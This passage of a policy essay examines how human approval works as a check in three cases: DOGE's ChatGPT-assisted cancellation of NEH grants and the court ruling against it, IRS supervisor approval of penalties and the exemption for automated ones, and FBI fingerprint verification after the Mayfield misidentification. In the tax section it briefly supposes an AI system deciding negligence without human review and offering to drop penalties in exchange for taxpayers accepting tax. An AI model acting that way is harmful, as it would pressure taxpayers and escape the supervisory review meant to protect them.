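Fox took part in choosing the grants to cancel, rejecting the objections, and writing and sending the letters. Only McDonald was in a position to check his work, and his own role had shrunk to that of an adviser. Even Brett Bobley, the NEH official who had helped compile the staff ratings, told a grantee that he had not realized the cancellations were happening.

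The typed signature made this easier. Canceling a grant required only an email account and "/s/" typed before McDonald's name, whereas certifying a payment required a personal credential.

### The three holdings

Organizations of scholars and writers sued, along with several grantees. McMahon ruled for them on three separate grounds.

Her first ground was freedom of speech. The government may choose its own message, but when it funds other people's speech, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their views. She found that NEH grants fund the grantees' own speech, since grantees can hold the copyright in their work and NEH tells them to state that the views expressed are not necessarily its own. She counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had ended solely because it linked them to DEI.

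The government argued that any judgment about viewpoint was ChatGPT's and not its own. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She was right, because if officials could disown a decision by having software suggest it, nobody would be accountable for decisions made that way.

McMahon's second ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified government discrimination. She held that DOGE had classified grants by race, sex, religion and similar traits without a rational link to any legitimate purpose, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. DOGE's search words included "Native", "Immigrant" and "Gay" but not "white" or "heterosexual", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.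 Fox defended canceling a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor in the Holocaust by saying that it concerned Jewish culture and "marginalized female voices".

Third, the court held that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Congress gave the NEH chair the power to make grants, and the law on what happens after an award also names the chair. Congress gave DOGE no role in either. The president's orders told agency heads to review grants "in consultation with" DOGE, which made it an adviser.

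### Who really decided

The first two holdings would stand no matter who chose which grants to terminate, because McDonald had no more right than Fox to discriminate. The third holding depends on who made that choice. If McDonald had made the decisions after listening to DOGE, the official with legal authority would have exercised that authority, and the plaintiffs would have needed a different argument.

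McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", and some evidence supports this. He let DOGE use his name, though he could have refused or told grantees that he had not agreed to the cancellations. He also testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", so he did not oppose cutting grants.

The evidence on the other side is stronger. McDonald told Fox in writing that the decision was Fox's, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had turned down McDonald's request. In his deposition, McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived while similar ones had not. He said he considered one late addition to DOGE's list, a Holocaust education program at Seton Hall University, neither DEI nor wasteful, yet he could not save it. McMahon called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf".

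McDonald objected to some cancellations, and they went ahead anyway. His authorization was therefore nominal, at least for the grants he tried to save. This goes further than deference, because a certifying officer who defers to software could still stop a payment by refusing. An auditor can check for the same problem elsewhere by finding a case in which the authorizing official refused and seeing whether the action went ahead. If the official has never refused, the auditor still has to ask whether a refusal would have stopped the action.

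McMahon's ruling does not make every rubber-stamp approval illegal. McDonald's brief resistance helped expose the arrangement. If he had signed the list without reading it or objecting, the plaintiffs would have had a much harder time proving that the decision was not his.

This is also where the ruling seems most vulnerable on appeal. McMahon decided the case without a trial, which a judge may do only if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. She set aside McDonald's sworn claim because the documents contradicted it so heavily. Another court might agree with her about who probably made the decisions and still require a trial, especially for the many grants that McDonald never tried to save.

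### The government's case

The government presented the terminations as an ordinary change of policy. Voters had elected a president who promised to end federal support for DEI, and he had ordered agencies to cut such spending. By the government's account, DOGE helped NEH apply those orders, McDonald made the final decisions, and Fox used ChatGPT only to highlight what was already in the grant descriptions. Federal rules also let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, "to the extent authorized by law".

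On free speech, the government argued that paying for some projects and not others does not silence anyone. The Supreme Court has upheld funding limits before, including a ban on spending family-planning grants on programs that offer abortion as a method of family planning. In a related case, Solicitor General D. John Sauer argued that the Constitution gives the government "significant flexibility when it acts as patron", according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. He added that a ruling against the administration would "hamstring every future administration".

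The funding argument is persuasive for future grants. A new president who prefers the American Revolution to the history of plastics should be able to fund more work on the Revolution, and priorities normally change somewhat after an election. The argument is weaker here because Congress had not excluded DEI from NEH's work. Congress had told the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE was also taking back grants that NEH had already awarded.

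The government also argued that the case was in the wrong court. The Tucker Act sends many claims for money under government contracts to the Court of Federal Claims, and the government said that a canceled grant was a dispute of this kind. It could cite two emergency orders from 2025 in which the Supreme Court had sided with it, at least in part, in other grant cases. McMahon answered that the grantees were relying on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, not on their contracts, and that the Court of Federal Claims could not grant the remedy they wanted. Jurisdiction may be the government's best argument on appeal, because the Supreme Court has not settled where such cases belong.

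### How the audit trail came out

When a court reviews an agency's decision, the agency has to hand over the record it based the decision on. The government at first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, for more than 1,400 terminations. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse counts 23, probably because the government added four two days before the judge ruled on the matter.) None of the documents explained how anyone had chosen which grants to terminate, and none mentioned ChatGPT.

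In July 2025, with little evidence beyond the two sides' written statements, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations on free speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. Formally, the agency's own acting chairman had sent the letters ending the grants.

In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to search DOGE's files and let the plaintiffs question its staff. The government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. It withheld another 96, claiming legal privilege, until she ordered it to release them. The material included the ChatGPT spreadsheets and evidence of the keyword searches. McMahon later reversed her view of the third claim.

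The case shows clearly why an audit trail has to include everyone who took part. The first 27 documents may all have been genuine, but they came only from the office whose name was on the letters. Getting most of the rest took two lawsuits and nine months, which a grantee who had lost $10,000 could hardly have managed alone.

The main working document was a shared spreadsheet that several people could edit, so a later reader may struggle to tell who wrote which cell and when. For a decision that ends someone's funding, the agency should also save a fixed copy of the list the chair approves, along with any questions put to an AI system and its answers.

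### The appeal

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. She did not order it to pay the grantees immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026, to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which had not ruled as of mid-November. The scholarly associations have their own appeal there over McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims about the closing of NEH offices and programs, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

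Other courts are divided on similar cuts. On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case about grants to University of California researchers, in which Sauer had made his argument. That left in place a ruling that the cancellations probably violated the First Amendment. But *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that the refusal does not decide the question for the rest of the country, and that another appeals court has lifted an order blocking two of the president's DEI directives. *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* (Bott, 2026) reports that four days before the refusal, judges on a third appeals court sounded skeptical of a nonprofit's challenge to cuts in its education grants.

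### The August 2025 order on grantmaking

While the lawsuit was under way, President Trump changed how agencies make new awards by signing Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, on August 7, 2025. The order requires each agency head to name a senior appointee to set up a review of new funding announcements and discretionary grants. Most senior appointees are political and leave with the president. They must check that awards fit the agency's priorities and the national interest and, where applicable, advance the president's policies. Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. The appointees must use their own judgment and may not simply ratify or routinely defer to others' recommendations.

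The argument for the order starts with public accountability. Voters can replace a president but not a panel of professors, whose members can share blind spots about which subjects matter. If the NEH chair approves nearly everything the experts recommend, people whom voters can't remove are in effect deciding how to spend public money. The order also addresses the tendency of later approvers to defer to earlier ones.

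The argument against it is that appointees are usually worse judges of the work. A scholar of Roman law can tell whether a new edition of the surviving laws would be accurate and useful, while an appointee reading a summary can tell little more than whether the subject appeals to the administration. Applicants will notice and may write proposals to please whoever is in office. The free speech problem could also return if reviewers use "the national interest" to reject projects whose views they dislike.

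Independent judgment also takes time. Reading 1,477 files for fifteen minutes each would take one person about 369 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Fox and Cavanaugh had about three weeks. An appointee with as many files to review will probably rely on short summaries and may well ask an AI system to write them.

The order would work best if program officers and outside scholars judged the quality of each project and the appointee decided which subjects to favor, preferably announcing them before anyone applies. An appointee who overruled the experts on quality would give written reasons. Used this way, the ban on routine deference is sensible and need not lower the 90% figure much.

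As worded, the ban covers advice from anyone, not only professors, so an appointee who receives a finished list of grants to cancel would have to judge that list too. On April 1, 2025, McDonald tried to do this for at least some of the grants, but two officials with no legal power over the grants overruled him.

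## Tax penalties: when a computer acts and no supervisor has to sign

A supervisor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally has to approve a tax penalty in writing when an examiner decides to impose it, but nobody has to approve the same penalty if a computer program proposes it and no employee gets involved.

Both rules come from section 6751(b) of the tax code, which Congress enacted in 1998. According to the text in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, the IRS may not assess a penalty (record it as a debt) until the "immediate supervisor" of the individual who made the "initial determination" has personally approved it in writing. A designated higher official may approve it instead. The section exempts some penalties by name, including those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

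Congress worried that IRS examiners would use penalties as threats. An examiner who thinks a taxpayer owes $12,000, but isn't sure of winning, could threaten a $2,400 penalty and offer to drop it if the taxpayer pays the tax. A Senate committee wrote in 1998 that the IRS should impose penalties only where appropriate and "not as a bargaining chip" (quoted in Mondaq's *Litigating IRS Penalty Approval*). Requiring a supervisor's signature makes it harder for an examiner to threaten a penalty that the facts do not support.

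This reason does not apply to a program that only sends notices, since it cannot offer anyone a deal. But the committee also wanted penalties to be appropriate, and such a program can still penalize the wrong person.

### Two taxpayers with the same penalty

Suppose a plumber and a translator each owe $40,000 in tax but report only $28,000. Each has understated the tax by $12,000. For an individual, an understatement is "substantial" if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, which here is $4,000. Both taxpayers therefore face the 20% penalty:

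0.20 × $12,000 = $2,400

An examiner audits the plumber and proposes the penalty, so a supervisor has to approve it. If the plumber goes to the Tax Court and the IRS cannot show that a supervisor approved the penalty, the plumber still owes the $12,000 but not the $2,400.

The IRS's Automated Underreporter program compares the translator's return with the payments clients reported, finds a gap, and generates a notice proposing the extra tax and the penalty. The translator has 30 days to reply. If no reply comes, the program generates a notice of deficiency, the formal letter that allows a taxpayer to go to the Tax Court before paying. Nobody audits the translator during this process, and no supervisor has to sign.

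A reply can change this, depending on what it says and who reads it. The table follows the final regulations in the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024) and the IRS positions described in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS managerial approval requirements for penalties*.

| What happens after the first notice | Must a supervisor approve the penalty? |
|---|---|
| The translator does not reply | No |
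| The notice comes back as undeliverable and the IRS finds no other address | No |
| The translator asks for more time and sends nothing else | No |
| The translator agrees to the penalty | No |
| The translator disputes the tax or the penalty, and an employee considers the reply before the notice of deficiency goes out | Yes |
| The translator disputes the tax or the penalty, but no employee considers the reply | No |

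The last row is troubling because the IRS needs no supervisor's signature if it fails to read the translator's letter. When a member of the public raised this problem, the IRS answered that its policy is to consider taxpayers' evidence fully and fairly. It added that if no employee made a determination, there is no employee whose supervisor could approve it. This reasoning follows from the statute's wording, but it does not help a translator whose letter the IRS has lost.

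### How the signature came to matter

In 2016 the Tax Court held that a supervisor could approve a penalty at any time before assessment, which can be long after the taxpayer and the examiner have finished arguing. A year later, the federal appeals court in New York made the rule much stricter in *Chai v. Commissioner*. The Tax Court had refused to consider the taxpayer's complaint about a missing approval because the taxpayer raised it after the trial. The appeals court reversed the penalty and held that the IRS must show supervisor approval as part of its own case, according to Midpage's *Chai v. Commissioner*. It also held that a supervisor must approve the penalty no later than the notice of deficiency, or the court filing if the IRS first claims the penalty there.

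Courts have disagreed about the deadline ever since, according to the *2026 Purple Book* (2025) of the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent official inside the IRS who helps taxpayers and proposes changes in the law. In 2019 the Tax Court moved the deadline earlier, to the first formal letter offering the taxpayer an appeal within the IRS. Two appeals courts rejected that approach in 2022, and a third did so in 2025 in *Swift v. Commissioner*. These courts allow approval until the penalty is assessed or the supervisor loses the power to decide, whichever comes first.

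The December 2024 regulations let the supervisor approve the penalty as late as the day the IRS mails the notice of deficiency. If the taxpayer has no right to go to the Tax Court before assessment, the supervisor has until assessment. In one of the regulations' examples, the approval is valid even though the supervisor gives it only after the taxpayer has agreed to the penalty and signed the examiner's report. An examiner could therefore threaten the plumber with a penalty, get the plumber to agree and ask the supervisor to sign afterwards, which largely defeats the purpose of the 1998 rule.

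The IRS replied that no court had found an employee using a penalty as a bargaining chip, and that none of its critics had given a specific example. This is weak evidence, because when such a threat works, the taxpayer settles and the case never reaches a court. The IRS's internal manual is stricter than the regulations and requires approval before sending any letter inviting the taxpayer to agree to a penalty.

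The regulations also define "immediate supervisor" as anyone responsible for reviewing the employee's penalty proposals. The reviewer must have been given that responsibility, so the House Ways and Means Committee (2025) exaggerated when it complained that examiners could get approval from "virtually any other employee". There is a more serious gap in another of the regulations' examples, where a supervisor emails an examiner suggesting an extra penalty, and the examiner checks the facts and adds it. The examiner counts as the person who proposed the penalty, so the supervisor may approve it even though it was the supervisor's own idea.

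Courts generally check that an approval exists, not how much thought it received. The Tax Court has refused to let taxpayers cross-examine a supervisor whose written approval was already in the record. *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty*, in The Tax Adviser, describes a more recent case in which the court rejected a claim that an approval was arbitrary. A supervisor who signs without reading the file can therefore meet the legal requirement.

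The House passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* in 2025, but it had not become law by May 2026. The bill would require approval before the IRS sends a taxpayer any written communication about a penalty. That would make it harder for the IRS to threaten penalties, at least in writing.

### The computer's supervisor

The Tax Court applied the exemption to a fully automated notice in *Walquist v. Commissioner*, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). A Minnesota couple left $1,215 of unemployment pay off their tax return and claimed a nonexistent deduction of $87,648. An IRS program calculated that they owed $13,832 in tax and a penalty of $2,766. It sent them a letter and, when they did not reply, a notice of deficiency. No examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

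Judge Albert Lauber held that the penalty was exempt because the program had applied a fixed formula without human involvement. He added that a penalty no person had reviewed could hardly be a bargaining chip. He quoted *King Lear* ("that way madness lies") in rejecting the suggestion that the computer was the "individual" who made the determination, because the court would then have to work out who its supervisor was.

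The reading fits the words of the statute, but the court reached it without hearing a serious argument on the other side. The couple represented themselves, claimed that US currency was not lawful money, and did not attend the trial. The program also got the amount wrong because it ignored the income the couple had reported. After they went to court, the IRS reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. An employee who compared the notice with the return might have caught the $322 error in the penalty before the IRS sent the notice.

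Two years later, Anna Walton, a consultant with lawyers, lost on the same point in a case reproduced in Tax Notes' *Individual Liable for Penalty; Supervisory Approval Not Required* (2021). She had omitted $169,425 of income, and she did not reply when the matching program proposed $62,514 in tax and a $12,503 penalty. She told the court she had relied on her accountant of about 20 years, which can be a valid excuse. The court rejected it because she had not read the return before he filed it. The court considered her excuse carefully, but only after a trial that many people could not afford over a $2,400 penalty.

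In 2023 the Tax Court extended the exemption to another penalty assessed by an IRS program, this one for "intentional disregard" of the duty to file wage forms, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023). The exemption therefore covers at least one penalty that depends on what the taxpayer intended.

### What auditors found when people had to sign

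In *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed a sample of 50 business returns with accuracy-related penalties. These include penalties for negligence and substantial understatement. TIGTA found no sign that a supervisor had approved the penalty in four cases (8%). Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

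The auditors also sampled 50 returns on which examiners had added more than $10,000 in tax but no accuracy-related penalty. For 13 of these (26%), the auditors found no sign that a supervisor had approved the decision not to propose a penalty. IRS policy requires this approval for substantial understatements, but section 6751(b) does not. An examiner can therefore avoid review more easily when doing a taxpayer a favor than when proposing a penalty.

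Review by the IRS's own appeals office changed far more. Among penalty cases that examiners closed in fiscal years 2015 through 2017, the appeals office had finished 195 by December 2018 and had reduced or eliminated the penalty in 183 of them (94%). Taxpayers presumably appealed the cases they thought they could win, and the office sometimes had new evidence or had reduced the tax itself. Even so, the first review evidently left many penalties that the IRS would not defend in full.

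TIGTA's next audit followed a scandal. In 2023 the Tax Court found that a supervisor had backdated a penalty approval and that IRS lawyers had been slow to correct a false statement to the court about it. The IRS then reviewed 1,268 cases involving the same type of tax shelter, in which investors claim large deductions for donating restrictions on the use of land. TIGTA's *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026) reports the results:

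| Cases | Number | Problems with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the Tax Court | 829 | 13 had no valid approval, including 7 with backdated approvals |
| Not in court | 439 | 6 lacked the documents to show that approval came in time |

The IRS gave up more than $68 million in penalties in the seven backdated cases. In the other six court cases, examiners had added an alternative penalty after the supervisor signed. The IRS disputes TIGTA's view of the six cases that were not in court, arguing that other documents show approval.

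These reviews covered every case in the group, so sampling error is not a concern, but audits of a shelter under such close scrutiny may not be typical of ordinary audits. TIGTA's auditors read all 439 files from cases outside court and rechecked the 13 failures. For the other 816 court cases, they appear to have relied on the IRS's finding that the approvals were valid. This is a weakness because the office whose lawyers had misinformed the court helped run the IRS's review.

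IRS lawyers found some of the problems by checking electronic file properties, which showed that someone had edited approval forms after the supervisor signed them. When the Treasury issued the 2024 regulations, it had rejected a proposal to require time-stamped digital signatures, calling the requirement a formality that could obstruct appropriate penalties. After the audit, the IRS agreed to encourage digital signatures but not to require them. The IRS should require them. The Treasury already makes certifying officers use a personal electronic credential, and a form that demands a new signature after every edit would make such tampering much harder.

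The IRS had no policy against backdating at the time, and the employees it disciplined received nothing worse than a written reprimand.

### Penalties for a state of mind

The strongest objection to the exemption concerns negligence, which the tax code defines to include any failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply. The matching program proposes a 20% negligence penalty when IRS data suggest that a taxpayer left out income reported to the IRS for a second year in a row. The National Taxpayer Advocate wants Congress to end the exemption for this penalty, so that an employee would have to determine negligence and a supervisor would have to approve the penalty.

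Suppose the translator left a client's payment off two tax returns in a row because the client kept sending the tax form to an old address. The program detects the omissions but not the reason for them. If its notice also goes to the old address, the translator will not reply, and the IRS will treat the negligence finding as unanswered. A taxpayer may also accept the extra tax without realizing that avoiding the penalty requires a separate answer.

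In *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* (2024), the National Taxpayer Advocate wrote that a computer "cannot perform this analysis". A year later, she wrote only that she "believes" a computer cannot do it accurately. The softer claim is wiser, because the objection to the current program is that it looks at too little evidence, and a better program could look at more. The Advocate does not estimate how many automated negligence penalties are wrong.

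The IRS rejected an earlier recommendation to have employees check these penalties. It said its procedures followed the law and "sound tax administration", according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Its practical case rests partly on the number of penalties. In fiscal year 2024, the IRS imposed 43.5 million income tax penalties on individuals, estates and trusts. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 3.6 million hours, or about 1,800 people working full-time for a year.

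But more than 98% of those penalties were for late filing, late payment, underpaid estimated tax or bad checks, and the Advocate accepts that computers can handle such mechanical penalties. That leaves about 700,000 others, only some of which are for negligence. Even half an hour of review for each would take about 175 people. The number of penalties is therefore a very strong reason not to require a supervisor's signature for late payments, but a fairly weak one for negligence.

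The IRS also has a good argument that software is more consistent than examiners. A program applies the same test to everyone, while the 2019 audit found that examiners had not considered a penalty in 10 of the 50 cases without one. However, the same test can be unfair to people who move often or do not understand the notice. A commentary in Tax Notes warns that the software in *Walquist* also handles claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. These workers are less likely to have a lawyer than the investors who escaped $68 million in penalties over backdated approvals.

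A test would settle much of this dispute. The IRS could randomly sample 1,000 automated negligence penalties, have employees contact the taxpayers, and count how many had a good excuse. If few did, occasional sampling might be enough, but if many did, the IRS should not issue the penalty until a person has read the case.

### If the program used judgment

Suppose the IRS gave an AI system the translator's return, bank records and letters, and let it decide whether the omission was negligent. The system would then send the notice without any employee reading the file. The penalty would probably be exempt from supervisor approval under the 2024 regulations, because the only test is whether an IRS program "automatically generates" a notice that proposes it.

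The translator could argue that the statute's word "calculated" covers multiplying $12,000 by 20% but not deciding whether someone made a reasonable attempt to comply. *Walquist* supports this argument, since Lauber relied on the fixed formula as well as the absence of a human examiner. The 2023 decision on intentional disregard favors the IRS. The translator's reading of the word is better, but the outcome would be uncertain.

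The AI system could also remove the one point where a person must now get involved. The exemption ends when "an IRS employee considers the response". If the AI system read and rejected the translator's objections, no employee would have considered them, and the penalty could stay exempt even though the translator had done everything the notice asked.

Congress's original worry would return if the system could also negotiate. An AI system that offered to drop the penalty if the translator accepted the tax would be using the penalty as a bargaining chip, perhaps in thousands of cases at once. The assumption in *Walquist* that an automated penalty could not be used this way would no longer hold.

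The current rule also gives the IRS a reason to save time by removing both the examiner and the supervisor, even when a case calls for judgment. If an examiner uses AI to draft a penalty and then proposes it, a supervisor must approve it, but the IRS doesn't need that approval if it removes the examiner.

Congress could fix this by limiting the exemption to penalties that a taxpayer can recompute from the statute and the figures in the notice. The $2,400 penalty for a substantial understatement would stay exempt. A finding of negligence would need an employee and a supervisor, whether a simple matching program or an advanced AI system had proposed it.

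## Fingerprint identification: should the second examiner know the first one's answer?

In 2004 the FBI Laboratory required a second examiner to confirm every fingerprint match. The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared the match, just as a supervisor who signs a negligence penalty knows what the tax examiner concluded. That year, three FBI examiners and an outside expert wrongly attributed a print from a terrorist attack to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

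Experiments mostly support blind review, which hides the first answer, but it takes more work and stops one expert from correcting another's reasoning.

### From a list of candidates to an arrest

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police recovered two usable fingerprints from a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent digital images of them to the FBI through INTERPOL. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed what happened next in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

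Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched three FBI databases. The system, which held the prints of more than 47 million people, returned a list of up to 20 candidates from each database for the examiner to judge, ranked by how closely they resembled the marked print. Green decided that the fourth candidate on one list was the source. He then followed the unit's normal practice and did not compare the rest of that list. The candidate was Mayfield, whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager in 1985, on a charge that did not lead to a conviction.

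Green showed the two prints to Michael Wieners, the head of his unit, who said the comparison looked good. For the formal check, Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years of experience, working on contract. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of using digital copies, and confirmed the match on March 19. Wieners then reviewed the result without doing a full examination. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger, which Wieners said gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch.

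At least two other examiners, neither of them the official verifier, looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other did not believe there had been a separate touch, but at most mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Their doubts went no further.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On April 13 it learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared his prints with the one from the bag and reached a negative result. Two days later the FBI's examiners, who had not found out why the Spanish disagreed, repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, someone a court may detain because his testimony matters to a criminal case.

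The judge then appointed Kenneth Moses, an independent expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had picked. On May 19 Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its match on May 24.

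| Who examined the print | What they already knew | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The computer's list of candidates | Mayfield |
| Massey | Green's match | Mayfield |
| Wieners | Green's and Massey's matches | Mayfield, without a full examination |
| Spanish police laboratory | The FBI's match | Not Mayfield |
| Moses | The FBI's match | Mayfield |

Even when they had Daoud's prints, the FBI's examiners found it hard to change their minds. Some still thought the print was Mayfield's, some thought it was Daoud's, and some suggested that each man had left part of it. Four examiners with 93 years of combined experience worked through a night and declared the print useless for identification. The laboratory did not attribute it to Daoud until mid-June.

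### Why the checks failed

Mayfield and Daoud have unusually similar fingerprints. Green had charted 15 points (places where a ridge ends or splits) that he believed the print shared with Mayfield's finger. Ten of them also roughly fitted Daoud's. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, and none was among the seven features Green had marked before the search. In the chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, the investigators concluded that Green had read these five into a blurred print after seeing them in Mayfield's, which they call circular reasoning.

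The automated search made such a mistake more likely. Daoud was not in the database, so the computer could only find the people whose prints looked most like his. One fingerprint expert told the investigators he had seen 25 to 30 false matches in 14 years of handling complaints, and that all but one came from automated searches. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that without knowing how many correct matches also came from searches. But a computer searching 47 million people may well find someone whose fingerprint is nearly the same as the culprit's, which will rarely be true of a suspect whom detectives find through witnesses.

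The FBI had asked a panel of outside experts to review the case, and several of them considered the later checks "tainted". The investigators did not find enough evidence to say that telling Massey the answer had tainted his check. He declined an interview and had left no notes of his reasoning. Wieners, however, told them that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

They also pointed out that Moses had reached the same conclusion although he had no FBI colleagues to offend. This is a good argument that office loyalty did not cause the error, but it does little to show that knowing the earlier answer was harmless, because Moses knew it too. He later said that after finding eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

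But the Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's answer, and they rejected it. We can't tell from this case whether a blind examiner would have caught the error, because every examiner in the table after the first already knew about the FBI's match. The case does show that hiring someone from outside is not enough to make a second opinion independent.

By the time the Spanish disagreed with the match, the FBI's examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. They had not known either fact when they declared the match, but the investigators thought that knowing them later had probably made the laboratory slower to reconsider. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more skeptical of the match if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman".

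### What the FBI changed

The investigators made 18 recommendations. In the chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, they asked the FBI to require examiners to record what they saw in a crime-scene print before comparing it in detail with a suspect's. They also wanted a small share of second checks to use non-matching pairs as decoys, so that a verifier could never assume a colleague had already found a match.

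The FBI adopted the first idea. By 2011, when the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published its follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*, examiners had to mark the features of a crime-scene print on one photograph before looking at any suspect's prints, and mark anything they noticed later on a second photograph. A reviewer can then see which features an examiner found only after looking at the suspect's print. In the Mayfield case, that would have drawn attention to the five false points.

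Decoys turned out to be difficult and slow to make, so the laboratory instead introduced blind review for cases where an examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print, as Green had. The blind examiner comes from a different team and gets an unmarked photograph, with no sign of the computer's search. Single prints that did not match go through the same process, so receiving a package does not reveal that someone has declared a match. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the first examiner's answer.

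Under these rules, a match based on a single print gets both an informed and a blind check. If an examiner matches several prints to the same person, the only check is by a verifier who knows the result. This is a reasonable way to limit the work, because an examiner is much less likely to match two or three prints to the same wrong person than to mismatch one.

The FBI did not fully accept the advice on disagreements. The investigators had suggested that new examiners start again when a verifier refused to confirm a match, since the verifier might otherwise be "talked into" agreeing. The FBI instead has the two examiners exchange notes and try to reach agreement, and managers step in if they can't. If the result is a match, a blind examiner then checks it, which is a good safeguard against one examiner wearing the other down. But the report to the police did not mention such disagreements,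 so a detective could read that the laboratory had confirmed a match without learning that an examiner had first refused to confirm it.

### What happens when examiners look again

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), the psychologist Itiel Dror and two other researchers describe how they used the Mayfield case, from the 2004 Madrid bombings, to test other examiners. Five experienced examiners had agreed to be tested at some point during the year, without knowing when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield, and told them to ignore that and judge for themselves. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier.

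Three of the five now said that the prints did not match. One could not decide, and only one declared a match again.

Dror tested only five examiners and had no comparison group who looked again without the misleading story. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) provide a rough substitute in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They retested 72 examiners after about seven months, giving each 25 pairs from an earlier test. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches. If each of Dror's examiners had the same 11% chance of changing their mind, the probability of at least four of the five doing so would be less than one in a thousand. The studies used different prints and time intervals, so this figure is only a guide, but ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation for Dror's result.

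The experiment is less informative about the effect of knowing a colleague's opinion. Dror's story was extreme, and it pushed examiners away from a match, while a verifier who knows the first examiner's answer usually feels pressure to find one.

The earlier test was an accuracy study that the same researchers published in 2011 with the FBI's support. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and five examiners made all of these errors. But they wrongly excluded 7.5% of pairs from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once.

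The most important result for a second reviewer is that other examiners who independently compared the same pairs caught all of the false matches and most of the missed matches. On average, about 23 examiners saw each pair.

Those pairs may have been easier than the one that fooled the FBI. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, therefore used candidates from the FBI's current search system, the kind of lookalikes that caused the Mayfield error. The study gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). The false match rate was 0.29%, about three times the earlier figure, but one examiner made most of the false matches. Again, no second examiner repeated a false match.

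Both results are encouraging for blind review, because they suggest that most false matches are one person's mistake. But the researchers did not tell any examiner a colleague's answer, so they measured how well blind review can work, not how much worse informed review is. The participants also knew they were in a study and may have taken extra care. A pair as confusing as Mayfield's and Daoud's is so rare that a few hundred test pairs may not include one.

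The retest raises doubts about the FBI's checks before 2004. If examiners abandon about one in ten of their own matches, usually because they are no longer sure, independent verifiers should sometimes refuse to confirm a colleague's. Even if the rate in ordinary cases were a tenth of that, verifiers would refuse about ten in every thousand matches. Wieners told the investigators that he had never resolved such a dispute since becoming a unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of matches. Examiners or supervisors may have settled a few disputes before they reached him, but it seems more likely that verifiers were deferring to their colleagues.

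### Nurses who check each other's medicines

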